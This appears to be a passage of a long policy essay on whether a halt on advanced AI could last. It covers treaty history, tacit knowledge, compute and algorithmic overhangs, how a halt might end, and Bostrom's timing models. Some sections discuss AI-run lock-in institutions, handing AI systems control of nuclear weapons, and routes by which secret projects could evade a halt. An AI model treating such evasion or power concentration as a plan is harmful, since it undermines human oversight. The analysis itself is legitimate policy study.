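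Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. A post on Astral Codex Ten treats the treaty's history as a warning that an agreement on AI will probably collapse if it has to last fifty years. The post also mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned little more than two years after it took effect.

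If START and New START count as one agreement, these four lasted about 93 years in total, or 23 years each on average. That implies about a 4 percent chance of an agreement ending each year, somewhat below the 6 percent implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A. The sample is tiny and includes only agreements that ended. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which nearly every country has joined, have each lasted more than fifty years. They may be more durable because they don't end when one country leaves, though the biological weapons treaty may have survived partly because nobody was checking compliance.

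The four agreements ended because leaders changed, trust broke down or a government came to think it would be better off without limits. Cheaper weapons were not the main cause in any of the four cases. An agreement on AI would face the same political dangers, as well as falling computing costs.

### Will everything possible eventually exist?

These cases cover a few decades, or at most a few centuries. A permanent ban has to last much longer, and the influential technological completion conjecture implies that it cannot. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states the conjecture as follows: if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide.

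Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology only delays it, because other research keeps improving instruments and scientific understanding. Eventually, people either reach the same capability by another route or the original route becomes so easy that it takes very little effort. The company with sixteen chips, for example, benefits from advances in chipmaking that phone buyers pay for.

The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a very long ban. It also allows for people to have a capability and never use it, which may be the case with human cloning. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because the dangerous step is building the system. People could know how to build one and choose not to, but the number of people who would have to make that choice would grow every year.

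Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent halt on AI would have to be the second kind of exception. If no such exceptions are possible, the halt could last forever only if science as a whole stopped, which would be the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

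Nobody can test the conjecture directly, because any technology people have avoided so far might still appear later. It also assumes that knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next.

### Can people forget how to build something?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged that assumption in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that building a nuclear bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died. Later generations would still have the textbooks and diagrams, but would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

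The history of the first atomic bomb supports this. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, initially thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives into exact shapes.

Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb also struggled. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still had to repeat most of the experiments. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos did not know how to make a container for molten plutonium, and they filled gaps in the explosives with adhesive tape. The dates in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, show that later programs generally took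 longer than the first.

| Country | Start of program | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the countries were poorer than the United States, and some worked with less urgency. All of them had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates do not show how long it took to design the bomb.

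Iraq provides a better test, because by the 1980s a country could buy much of the equipment that countries had earlier had to invent for their nuclear programs. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and software from Western companies and searched the published research thoroughly. After about fifteen years it still had no nuclear bomb, and inspectors found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

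Skills can also weaken quickly. During the test moratorium that began in 1958, American designers came to rely more on computer models, and some senior staff left. When testing resumed, the designers found they had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the skills for building nuclear weapons might disappear only after a break of about two generations, and they do not claim that this loss would make a ban permanent. They give three reasons why rebuilding would still be easier than the original invention. People would know that a bomb is possible, related industries such as nuclear power would preserve some of the skills, and there might be a simpler way to build a crude weapon.

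An American experiment in the 1960s supports the last of these points. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design that experts considered credible, but they did not have to build it, and tacit skill matters most in building.

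The loss of skill would mainly give other countries more time to respond. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction. It slows a secret program, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to find it before it succeeds. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that governments wanting disarmament to last should dismantle the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. Krueger's plan to dismantle the AI chip industry follows similar logic.

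### How much of AI is tacit?

Training a frontier model also takes skills that textbooks do not teach. Engineers have to notice when a run is going wrong, work out whether the cause is a faulty chip or a bad setting, and judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale.

AI developers can write down far more of their work than bomb designers can. A training program is a set of exact instructions, and a copy of it behaves almost the same on similar chips. In 2022 Meta published the code for OPT-175B, a large language model, along with the engineers' logbook, which records dozens of restarts after hardware failures. Sixteen H100 chips could complete a run of about that size in a year or two. So a small group could learn a lot from public records about training a model on the scale it could afford, but much less about a run that uses 100,000 chips.

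Mistakes also set AI developers back less than they did bomb designers. A country may have enough plutonium for only a few tests, while an AI developer can run thousands of small experiments and see within hours whether a change helps. People who had lost the skill could therefore relearn it fairly quickly, as long as they had chips.

The biggest difference is that AI models can preserve the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge exists only in people and is lost when they die. Today's open-weight models can already write training code, find errors in it and suggest experiments, and anyone can keep a copy. A group that downloaded a copy fifty years into a halt would have an assistant trained on the methods of 2026. The model might not have everything the best engineers knew, but what it had would not fade with time.

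Losing the know-how to develop AI therefore seems unlikely to protect a halt unless governments also get rid of the chips. Making advanced chips depends much more on tacit skill than developing AI does. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and still delayed production, citing a shortage of skilled workers. If the most advanced factories closed for two generations, rebuilding the industry might take decades, but only if the phone-chip factories that use the same skills closed too.

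### The tool that a ban would give up

Even if the technology stayed out of reach, some institution would have to keep enforcing the ban, and few institutions last long. The Soviet Union survived for 69 years and the Tokugawa shogunate for 265. National constitutions written since 1789 have lasted less than twenty years on average, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, but its teachings and its power have changed a great deal. A permanent ban would need an institution that survives and keeps the same rule.

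Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make such institutions possible for the first time. Human institutions change because their founders die and their successors want different things. They also fall to coups, revolts and foreign enemies. An AI system does not have to age. Its owners can store exact copies in many places, compare them to detect errors, and restore the original if its goals begin to drift. The founders could also leave an AI that understands what they meant, so later officials could ask it how to apply an old rule to a new situation.

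If AI systems also ran the police and the army, the institution would not depend on the loyalty of human soldiers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most great powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years or longer.

A ban on advanced AI would therefore rule out the best tool for making the ban permanent. Existing models could still help inspectors read records and look for hidden data centers, but the system would have to be run by people, who can change their minds. Exempting an AI that enforces the ban would not solve the problem, because nobody could safely give a system that much power without knowing how to make it trustworthy. Once people knew that, the main reason for the ban would be much weaker.

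In Plan A's scenario, governments wait until about 2040, when they are confident that their AI systems are trustworthy, and then give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of starting a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, this removes most of the danger of waiting, because a coup or a broken treaty could no longer lead to disaster. If the AI systems then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, humanity could do so with much less risk. The same arrangement could make a tyranny or an honest mistake permanent, so governments would have to be right about both the AI systems and the rules they gave those systems.

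## What builds up during a halt

Few institutions last long enough to enforce a permanent ban, so a halt on AI would probably end one day, by decision or by failure. By then, chips may be cheaper and more plentiful, and researchers may know better methods. If the ban has kept developers from using these advances, AI could improve suddenly when the halt ends.

### Two kinds of overhang

A *compute overhang* is computing power that developers could quickly use for training if the halt allowed it. Suppose a halt limits the size of training runs, but companies keep building data centers to run permitted AI for customers. On the day the limit ends, a developer can switch a large share of those data centers to a single run dozens of times larger than any before it. Without the halt, developers would have reached that size in several smaller steps and could have studied the model produced at each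 step.

An *algorithmic overhang* consists of better methods that nobody has yet applied to a large model. Researchers might keep testing ideas in small experiments throughout the halt. When the halt ended, a developer could use all the successful ideas in its first large run and get a much more capable model from the same chips.

Gains in computing power and in training methods multiply. With ten times the computing power and methods that need a tenth of the computation, a developer could train as if it had a hundred times the computing power. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests measuring an overhang this way, by how far leading developers could quickly scale up training if the rules allowed it.

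A similar buildup can happen without a ban. Newman (2026) writes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that the World Wide Web quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because the ingredients already existed.

### The size depends on what stops

How much builds up depends mainly on which activities the halt allows. The table shows the increase after three years for several cases, using growth rates from the earlier calculations.

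| What continues during the halt | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep building data centers at the pace in Gan's models | 4× | 64× the installed computing power |
| Chips only get cheaper, at close to today's pace | 1.35× | 2.5× the computing power per dollar |
| Chips get cheaper at the slower pace a ban might produce | 1.1× | 1.3× the computing power per dollar |
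| Algorithms improve at their historical pace | 3× | 27× the efficiency |
| Algorithms improve at the pace of a small, isolated community | 1.3× | 2.2× the efficiency |
| Research and chip production both stop | None | No increase |

A halt that limited only training runs could leave developers with about 1,700 times (64 × 27) the effective computing power they had at the start. If it also slowed research and closed most AI data centers, they would have about three times as much as at the start. If chip production stopped completely, the stock of hardware would shrink as chips wore out, though perhaps slowly. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that old AI chips stay in use and don't lose value very fast.

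The 64-fold increase is in hardware already installed in data centers with power and cooling, whereas the 2.5-fold increase reflects only lower prices. A developer still has to order those chips and find somewhere to put them.

The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.5 in less than seven months and by a factor of 64 in two years and seven months. Three years of cheaper chips is a small overhang by industry standards, because most of the growth in frontier runs has come from companies spending more.

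The mildest halts would therefore build up the largest overhangs. A ban on superintelligence that let companies keep selling today's AI would give them a strong reason to build more data centers. The moratorium on new data centers that Sanders drafted in March 2026 would leave far less hardware available when the halt ended.

### OpenAI's argument for building early

The best-known use of the overhang argument came from OpenAI, which wanted to build AI soon. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that society would adapt better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one. Many at the company thought it safest for human-level AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early start to slow the later stages by leaving "less of a compute overhang".

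The post did not explain the reasoning further, but Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. On his account, the dangerous period lies between AI that is a little smarter than people and AI that is far smarter. Researchers would want that period to last as long as possible so they could study the weaker systems and perhaps get their help. If developers have already found all the easy improvements in algorithms, the only way forward is to build bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. But if they have held back, the first very capable AI might find those improvements itself and advance quickly without anyone noticing.

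Alexander doubted that this justified hurrying. Hurrying gives up time now for time later, and that trade works only if companies and governments behave well when the dangerous period comes. Safety researchers also told him that they already had plenty to study in existing systems.

One reader raised a different problem in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post. The reader pointed out that in 2023 companies could still greatly increase their spending on computing power. If human-level AI arrived before they had done so, they could scale it up very fast, so the overhang would be large because the AI had come early. The same reader distinguished two ways AI could be delayed by ten years. Researchers could work steadily the whole time, or they could stop and then build the system almost at once. Only the second would create the kind of overhang a halt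 might cause.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a fuller version of OpenAI's case, warns that a moratorium on large training runs would lead to a larger compute overhang. But it allows that other safety gains could outweigh the benefits of a slow transition.

### The pause debate of 2023

Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, reports that nobody would defend a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. Overhang was one of the main reasons. A short pause might slightly slow progress in algorithms, but Alexander wrote that it would not slow progress in hardware at all, so six months of gradual progress would turn into one giant jump.

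"Giant" overstates the effect of a six-month pause. If chips get 1.35 times cheaper each year, they get about 1.16 times cheaper in six months. Even a doubling of installed computing power is less than half a year's normal growth in the computing power used for frontier runs. The argument is much stronger against a pause of many years.

Some participants preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better systems to study. Others wanted a total stop, which Alexander thought might gain a few decades before people could train advanced AI on a laptop. The researcher Nora Belrose opposed pausing. She expected countries outside the agreement to catch up, after which political pressure would make it hard to lift the restrictions gradually. Matthew Barnett feared that an indefinite pause might collapse and release the whole overhang at once.

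### Early building did not keep progress slow

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) points out that this contradicted the argument of the year before. If cheap and plentiful computing power makes the later stages of AI dangerously fast, a company worried about that should not try to increase the supply. Altman did not give up the ambition, and in August 2025 he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

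Progress has since sped up, with METR's time horizons doubling in less time than before. AI also does a growing share of the research at OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP.

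OpenAI was right that developers would use up the spare computing power, and by May 2026 Newman was describing a "compute crunch". But the shortage did not keep progress slow, because companies paid for far more chips and AI began to speed up research. Progress might have been even faster after a later start, with more hardware already available. OpenAI had also said in 2023 that it expected the final stages to go quickly however the transition began. Still, the last three years give little reason to think that building AI early slows progress later.

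AI has at least kept advancing in steps. OpenAI came to expect continuous improvement instead of one dramatic breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. But steps that come every few weeks may give society no more time to adapt than a single jump would.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If halts usually cause overhangs, the history of technology should contain some examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He examined several hundred graphs from two sources: the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of a technology over time, and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had collected for a study of sudden progress. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause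 had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to explain the growth afterwards.

He found no good example, and the closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Records then rose very fast for two years, but they never quite got back to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Jet engines had improved throughout the gap, but armed forces kept most of them until airliners began to use them in 1958. Few people spent much money on the record, so those trying to break it may simply have been slow to try jet engines.

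Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by rapid growth, but those pauses came when engineers had got all they could from one design and needed another. Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. He could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden large fall in price.

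Heninger offers several explanations. Temporary bans tend to last, and when governments lift them, they often keep some restrictions, as they did with DNA experiments after 1975. He cites a study of closely decided state referendums in which about 40 percent of the policies were still in force a century later. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may be slow to return. And if the banned technology made up much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly.

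The last explanation applies to AI only if the ban reduces sales of AI chips, and that depends on whether companies can still sell permitted AI. One reader noted a more basic difference, which is that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. The search also had few real tests to draw on, because governments have seldom banned an important technology, let its main input improve for years and then removed the ban completely.

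Readers of a LessWrong version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested a military case. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 limited warship construction until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. One reader counted about seven American aircraft carriers at the start of the Second World War and the equivalent of 61 by 1945. Heninger found that the figures for navy sizes were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He also thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country chooses to spend. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and it would have built a large number even without the treaty.

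### Modern chess programs on old computers

Heninger studied hardware that improves while a technology stands still. Researchers can use chess to measure something related, which is how much a better method can get out of existing hardware. Hippke ran the experiment in 2019, published it in August 2020 and later summarized it in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

He had Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, play 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, then used old benchmark results to work out which computer would have run it at that speed. On modern hardware, the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was about 3,400. At the speed of an ordinary 1997 desktop, it was still about 3,000. It fell to about 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov,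 only at the speed of a desktop chip sold in 1994.

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov using 480 special chess chips. With the methods of 2020, an ordinary computer could have beaten him in 1994. Hippke estimates the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

The program had more memory in the experiment than a typical 1994 machine had, but he found that this made little difference. A more serious limitation is that chess is a single, narrow problem, and programmers had spent decades refining their chess programs. Nobody knows whether general AI has as much room for improvement. One reader also noted that the result shows how inefficient programs were in the 1990s but is little evidence of how inefficient they are now.

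Even so, the experiment shows a danger that is missing from the table. If research stops during a halt, no new methods accumulate, but the existing chips can still be good enough for a method nobody has found yet, and the first person to find it would not need new ones.

Hippke's figures also suggest that the same buildup of computing power can improve performance by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. Starting from the slowest computers, giving Stockfish 64 times as much computing power raised its rating by about 1,140 points, roughly the difference between a club player and the best programs of the early 2000s. Near the top of the range, the same increase added only about 180 points. If general AI has similarly diminishing returns, an overhang could matter less than its size suggests, though time horizons show no sign of leveling off.

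### Later, but not higher

An overhang might only bring AI back to where it would have been without the halt. For Stein-Perlman, one of the main questions is whether a developer that resumes training continues at its old rate or catches up with the path it would have followed.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to calculate the answer for one scenario. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything. As in Gan's model of two rivals, growth in computing power doubles the speed of research every year. If a developer pauses at the start and computing power keeps growing, then

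2^(finish ÷ 12) = 2^(18 ÷ 12) + 2^(pause ÷ 12) − 1,

where both times are in months from the start. The last two terms represent the research that the developer missed during the pause and has to make up.

| Length of pause | Work after the restart | Finish | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 18 | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
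| 24 months | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months |

If the developer had never paused, it would have had the same chips and more experience, so it reaches every stage later than it otherwise would have. But after a three-year pause, it does 18 months of work in less than four months. People who say that a restart only catches up are right about how capable AI would be on a given date, but researchers would still have less time to study each new system.

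The speed comes almost entirely from the growing stock of computing power. If the only change during the three years was that chips got cheaper, by a factor of 1.35 a year, and computing power then went back to doubling every six months, the same work would take about 13 months. If nothing accumulated, it would take the usual 18 months.

AI could get further than it would have without a halt only if the halt's end led to spending that would not otherwise have happened. A war could lead to such spending. Wartime budgets did more to produce the American carriers of 1945 than anything that had accumulated under the treaty, and a government that learned of a rival's secret project might spend on AI in the same way.

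### Chips, power and people

Gan's model also lets a developer use its whole stock of chips from the day the pause ends, which may be too fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that data centers needing more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build. Meta expects to complete one in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. The company Crusoe hoped to expand a site in Texas to 1.2 gigawatts in about two years. Substantially increasing an existing chip factory's capacity also takes around two years.

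These delays would mostly remove the danger from cheap chips that nobody had bought yet. A developer that had to order chips and wait for power would advance over years, much as developers do now. The delays would offer little protection if the data centers were already running permitted AI, because the developer would only have to change what the chips run.

The engineering would still take time. A training run 64 times larger than any before it would probably fail in new ways, so a careful developer would first try some intermediate sizes, each of which might take weeks or months. Skilled staff may also have left for other work, though a company that had spent the halt selling permitted AI would have kept many of them.

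### Preventing the pile-up

Governments can try to avoid an overhang, most directly by limiting chip production as well as training, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Plan A instead lets computing power grow throughout the agreement, which is why Forethought would limit new chips first. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

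Governments could also release a stockpile slowly. If a limit on training runs doubled every three months after the halt, developers would take 18 months to reach a 64-fold increase, and regulators could stop raising it if a new model proved dangerous. Belrose's objection applies to this schedule, which might not last because rivals may be catching up by the time governments lift a halt, and companies may be demanding access to all their chips.

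An algorithmic overhang is harder to prevent, because governments would have to restrict research and nobody can cap the number of ideas. Some hardware progress would also continue because of demand for phones and games. A well-designed halt could keep the overhang small for several years, but even slow progress adds up over several decades. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.1, a given budget would buy about 36 times as much effective computing after ten years and almost 1,300 times as much after twenty.

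### If the halt ends in secret

Several of these replies assume that a halt ends openly. A government that breaks the halt in secret does not need investors to return, and no schedule for releasing chips will slow it down. The tendency of temporary bans to become permanent would not stop it either, and if anything, a longer ban gives it more time to prepare.

A defector that restarts AI development still only catches up to where AI would have been without the halt, but this is no longer reassuring because the defector is competing with countries that have stood still. It also catches up faster the longer computing power has kept growing, as in Gan's model of two rivals.

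Limits on chips and power still apply, and they constrain a secret project more than a lawful one because it has to hide whatever it buys. They fail if the defector is a government that can take over its own declared data centers. The outcome then depends on how much hardware the halt allowed that government to build, so limiting chip production is the most reliable response to secret defection.

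Better methods would help a hidden project more than anything else in the table, because it could use them without acquiring more chips. Suppose a project has 1 percent of the computing power that a leading developer had when the halt began. After three years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, it could work as if it had 27 percent. If the halt had slowed progress to a 1.3-fold gain a year, the figure would be about 2 percent.

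## Permanent stagnation or a dangerous restart

A halt on advanced AI could end in four ways. Governments could lift it once they judged AI safe enough. The agreement could collapse and lead to an open race. One state could secretly build a forbidden system while the others kept to the halt. Or a small group could find a method efficient enough to build one with only a few chips.

| Ending | Who leads afterward | Warning for others | Speed of progress | Use of safety research from the halt |
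|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly lifting | Developers that governments approve | Months or years | As fast as governments allow | High, if approval depends on it |
| Political collapse | Whoever then has the most chips and skilled staff | Some, because disputes are public | Fast, especially if chips have piled up | Partial, because racing developers skip slow precautions |
| Secret advance by a state | The cheating government | Little or none | Very fast in large data centers, slow on hidden chips | Only what its own experts can apply |
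| Breakthrough by a small group | The group, until its method leaks | None | Slow at first, then fast once richer actors copy the method | Depends on what the group knows and cares about |

### Who would lead after each ending

Lifting the halt in an orderly way gives safety research its best chance, because governments can require developers to apply its findings before they proceed. A serious risk would still remain. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted Plan A.

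By the time a halt collapsed politically, the country that led before it might have lost much of its lead. Forethought notes that under Plan A, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80 percent before the agreement to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent. With a larger share and access to the same published methods, China would have a much better chance of winning a race in 2040 than it has now, and Forethought fears that a decisive victory could leave one dictator ruling the world. A halt that froze the number of chips would preserve more of the American lead in hardware.

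Other governments would probably see a political collapse of the halt coming. Russia, for example, suspended its part in New START three years before the treaty expired. A secret advance might give them only days of warning, and Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centers might not help. Forethought compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, in which fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. By the same logic, a government that discovered a cheater might not attack the cheater's data centers, for fear of losing its own.

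Researchers on a secret project could read published safety research, but they could not ask outsiders to check their system. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even an open exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

A small group that made a breakthrough would at first have too few chips to do much with it. The greater danger is that its method would leak. A government with a large stock of chips could then apply the method immediately, which could set off a race between states.

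How a halt is likely to end depends on the yearly probability of each ending relative to the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year brings a 2 percent chance of an orderly lifting, a 2 percent chance of political collapse, and a 0.5 percent chance each of a secret state advance and a small-group breakthrough. The total is 5 percent, so the halt has a 40 percent chance (2 ÷ 5) of ending in an orderly way. If governments adopted a permanent ban and never reconsidered it, the chance of an orderly ending would fall to zero.

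### What a halt gains and what it loses

A halt would give safety researchers time and inspectors practice. The public could also decide what it wants from AI before the technology arrives.

Safety researchers can learn more from some AI systems than from others. Bostrom expects safety research to advance at a moderate pace until human-level AI exists and then to speed up sharply. For weeks or months, researchers could make rapid progress by testing the real system and using it to help. Progress would stay fast for about another year, return to its earlier pace for several years, and then become very slow. On this view, a short pause just after human-level AI appears would improve safety more than an equally long pause years earlier.

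Past safety research gives this some support. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no system remotely like a general intelligence to study, and worked mainly on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. Researchers would be better placed if a halt began now, because they would still have models that rival skilled people at many coding tasks. However, they would miss any dangers that appear only in stronger systems.

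A worldwide halt would stop careful developers from using a lead over their rivals to do safety work. Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also says that it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is only a few months. This loss would therefore be small. The loss of skilled people could be more serious. Most engineers would find other work, but some of the least scrupulous might join secret projects and keep their skills.

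A badly designed halt could also make a better one harder to achieve. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can use up political will and the leaders' head start while computing power accumulates, though it says even a naive slowdown is probably better than nothing. Bostrom adds that if people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

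His list of dangers also includes secret programs, conflict over accusations of cheating, economic recession, an overhang and a lasting system of control. Supporters of a halt can fairly answer that many of these are dangers of a failed halt, and so are reasons to design it well. But governments cannot know in advance that their halt will succeed.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. In his paper, he considers only the interests of people alive today.

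In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless the launch kills everyone. If *x* is the chance that it does, launching immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on those very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 percent.

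Governments can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

delay = ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)] ÷ r,

where *p* is the risk of launching now and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m* before superintelligence (1/40) and *n* afterward (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

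Suppose the risk of launching now is 50 percent. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, and if it halves the risk each year, four years are enough. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. No rate of progress justifies a ten-year delay at this starting risk. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the longest justified delay is about 20 years. A century's delay is justified only if the starting risk is above roughly 97 percent.

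These figures are based on valuing every future year of life equally. If people care less about the distant future, they should wait somewhat longer. The best delay is also longer if medicine can slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

In his more detailed models, which include the burst of safety progress, the best course is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

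In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He points out that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live for a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

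A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper to argue for speed, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the paper's moral view correct overall, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view.

The answer depends heavily on how much one cares about future generations. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who cares mainly about future people can accept a halt of several centuries, as long as it eventually ends. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a halt of one century is almost the same as a permanent one, because nearly all of those people would die before it ended.

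### Slowing down instead of stopping

Supporters of a slowdown hope to gain time for safety research without giving up the benefits of better AI. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that the transition to superintelligence should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Researchers could then study each new system before anyone built a stronger one. People would also benefit from AI while the agreement lasted, which might help keep the agreement popular.

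Astral Codex Ten gives another reason not to stop completely. According to the post, preventing technological progress for too long can trap a civilization in pessimism, paranoia and fights over a fixed amount of wealth, and escape is nearly impossible. If so, a halt could damage the institutions meant to end it.

Critics of a slowdown doubt that stronger AI would help solve the safety problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who use AI systems for safety research to reach wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, but doubts that people would accept it and stop. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a full shutdown.

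Supporters of a slowdown ask how anyone would know when it is safe to proceed after a halt. Governments would have to answer the same question under a slowdown each time they raised the limit. Inspectors might find a full stop simpler to enforce, because they would only have to check that nobody was training forbidden models.

Other critics reject the goal itself. A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls Plan A's handover to AI, barely more than a decade away, "indescribably abhorrent". Someone with that view would not see a slowdown as a compromise. People who think superintelligence is far off, by contrast, see no reason to accept the burdens of either a slowdown or a halt.

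A shutdown can be closer to Plan A than its name suggests. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's description of the best version of a shutdown, in which governments would accept that the shutdown will eventually end, stop AI from becoming more capable, spend several years deciding what to do, and then resume development. This conditional halt differs from Plan A mainly in how soon AI starts to improve again.

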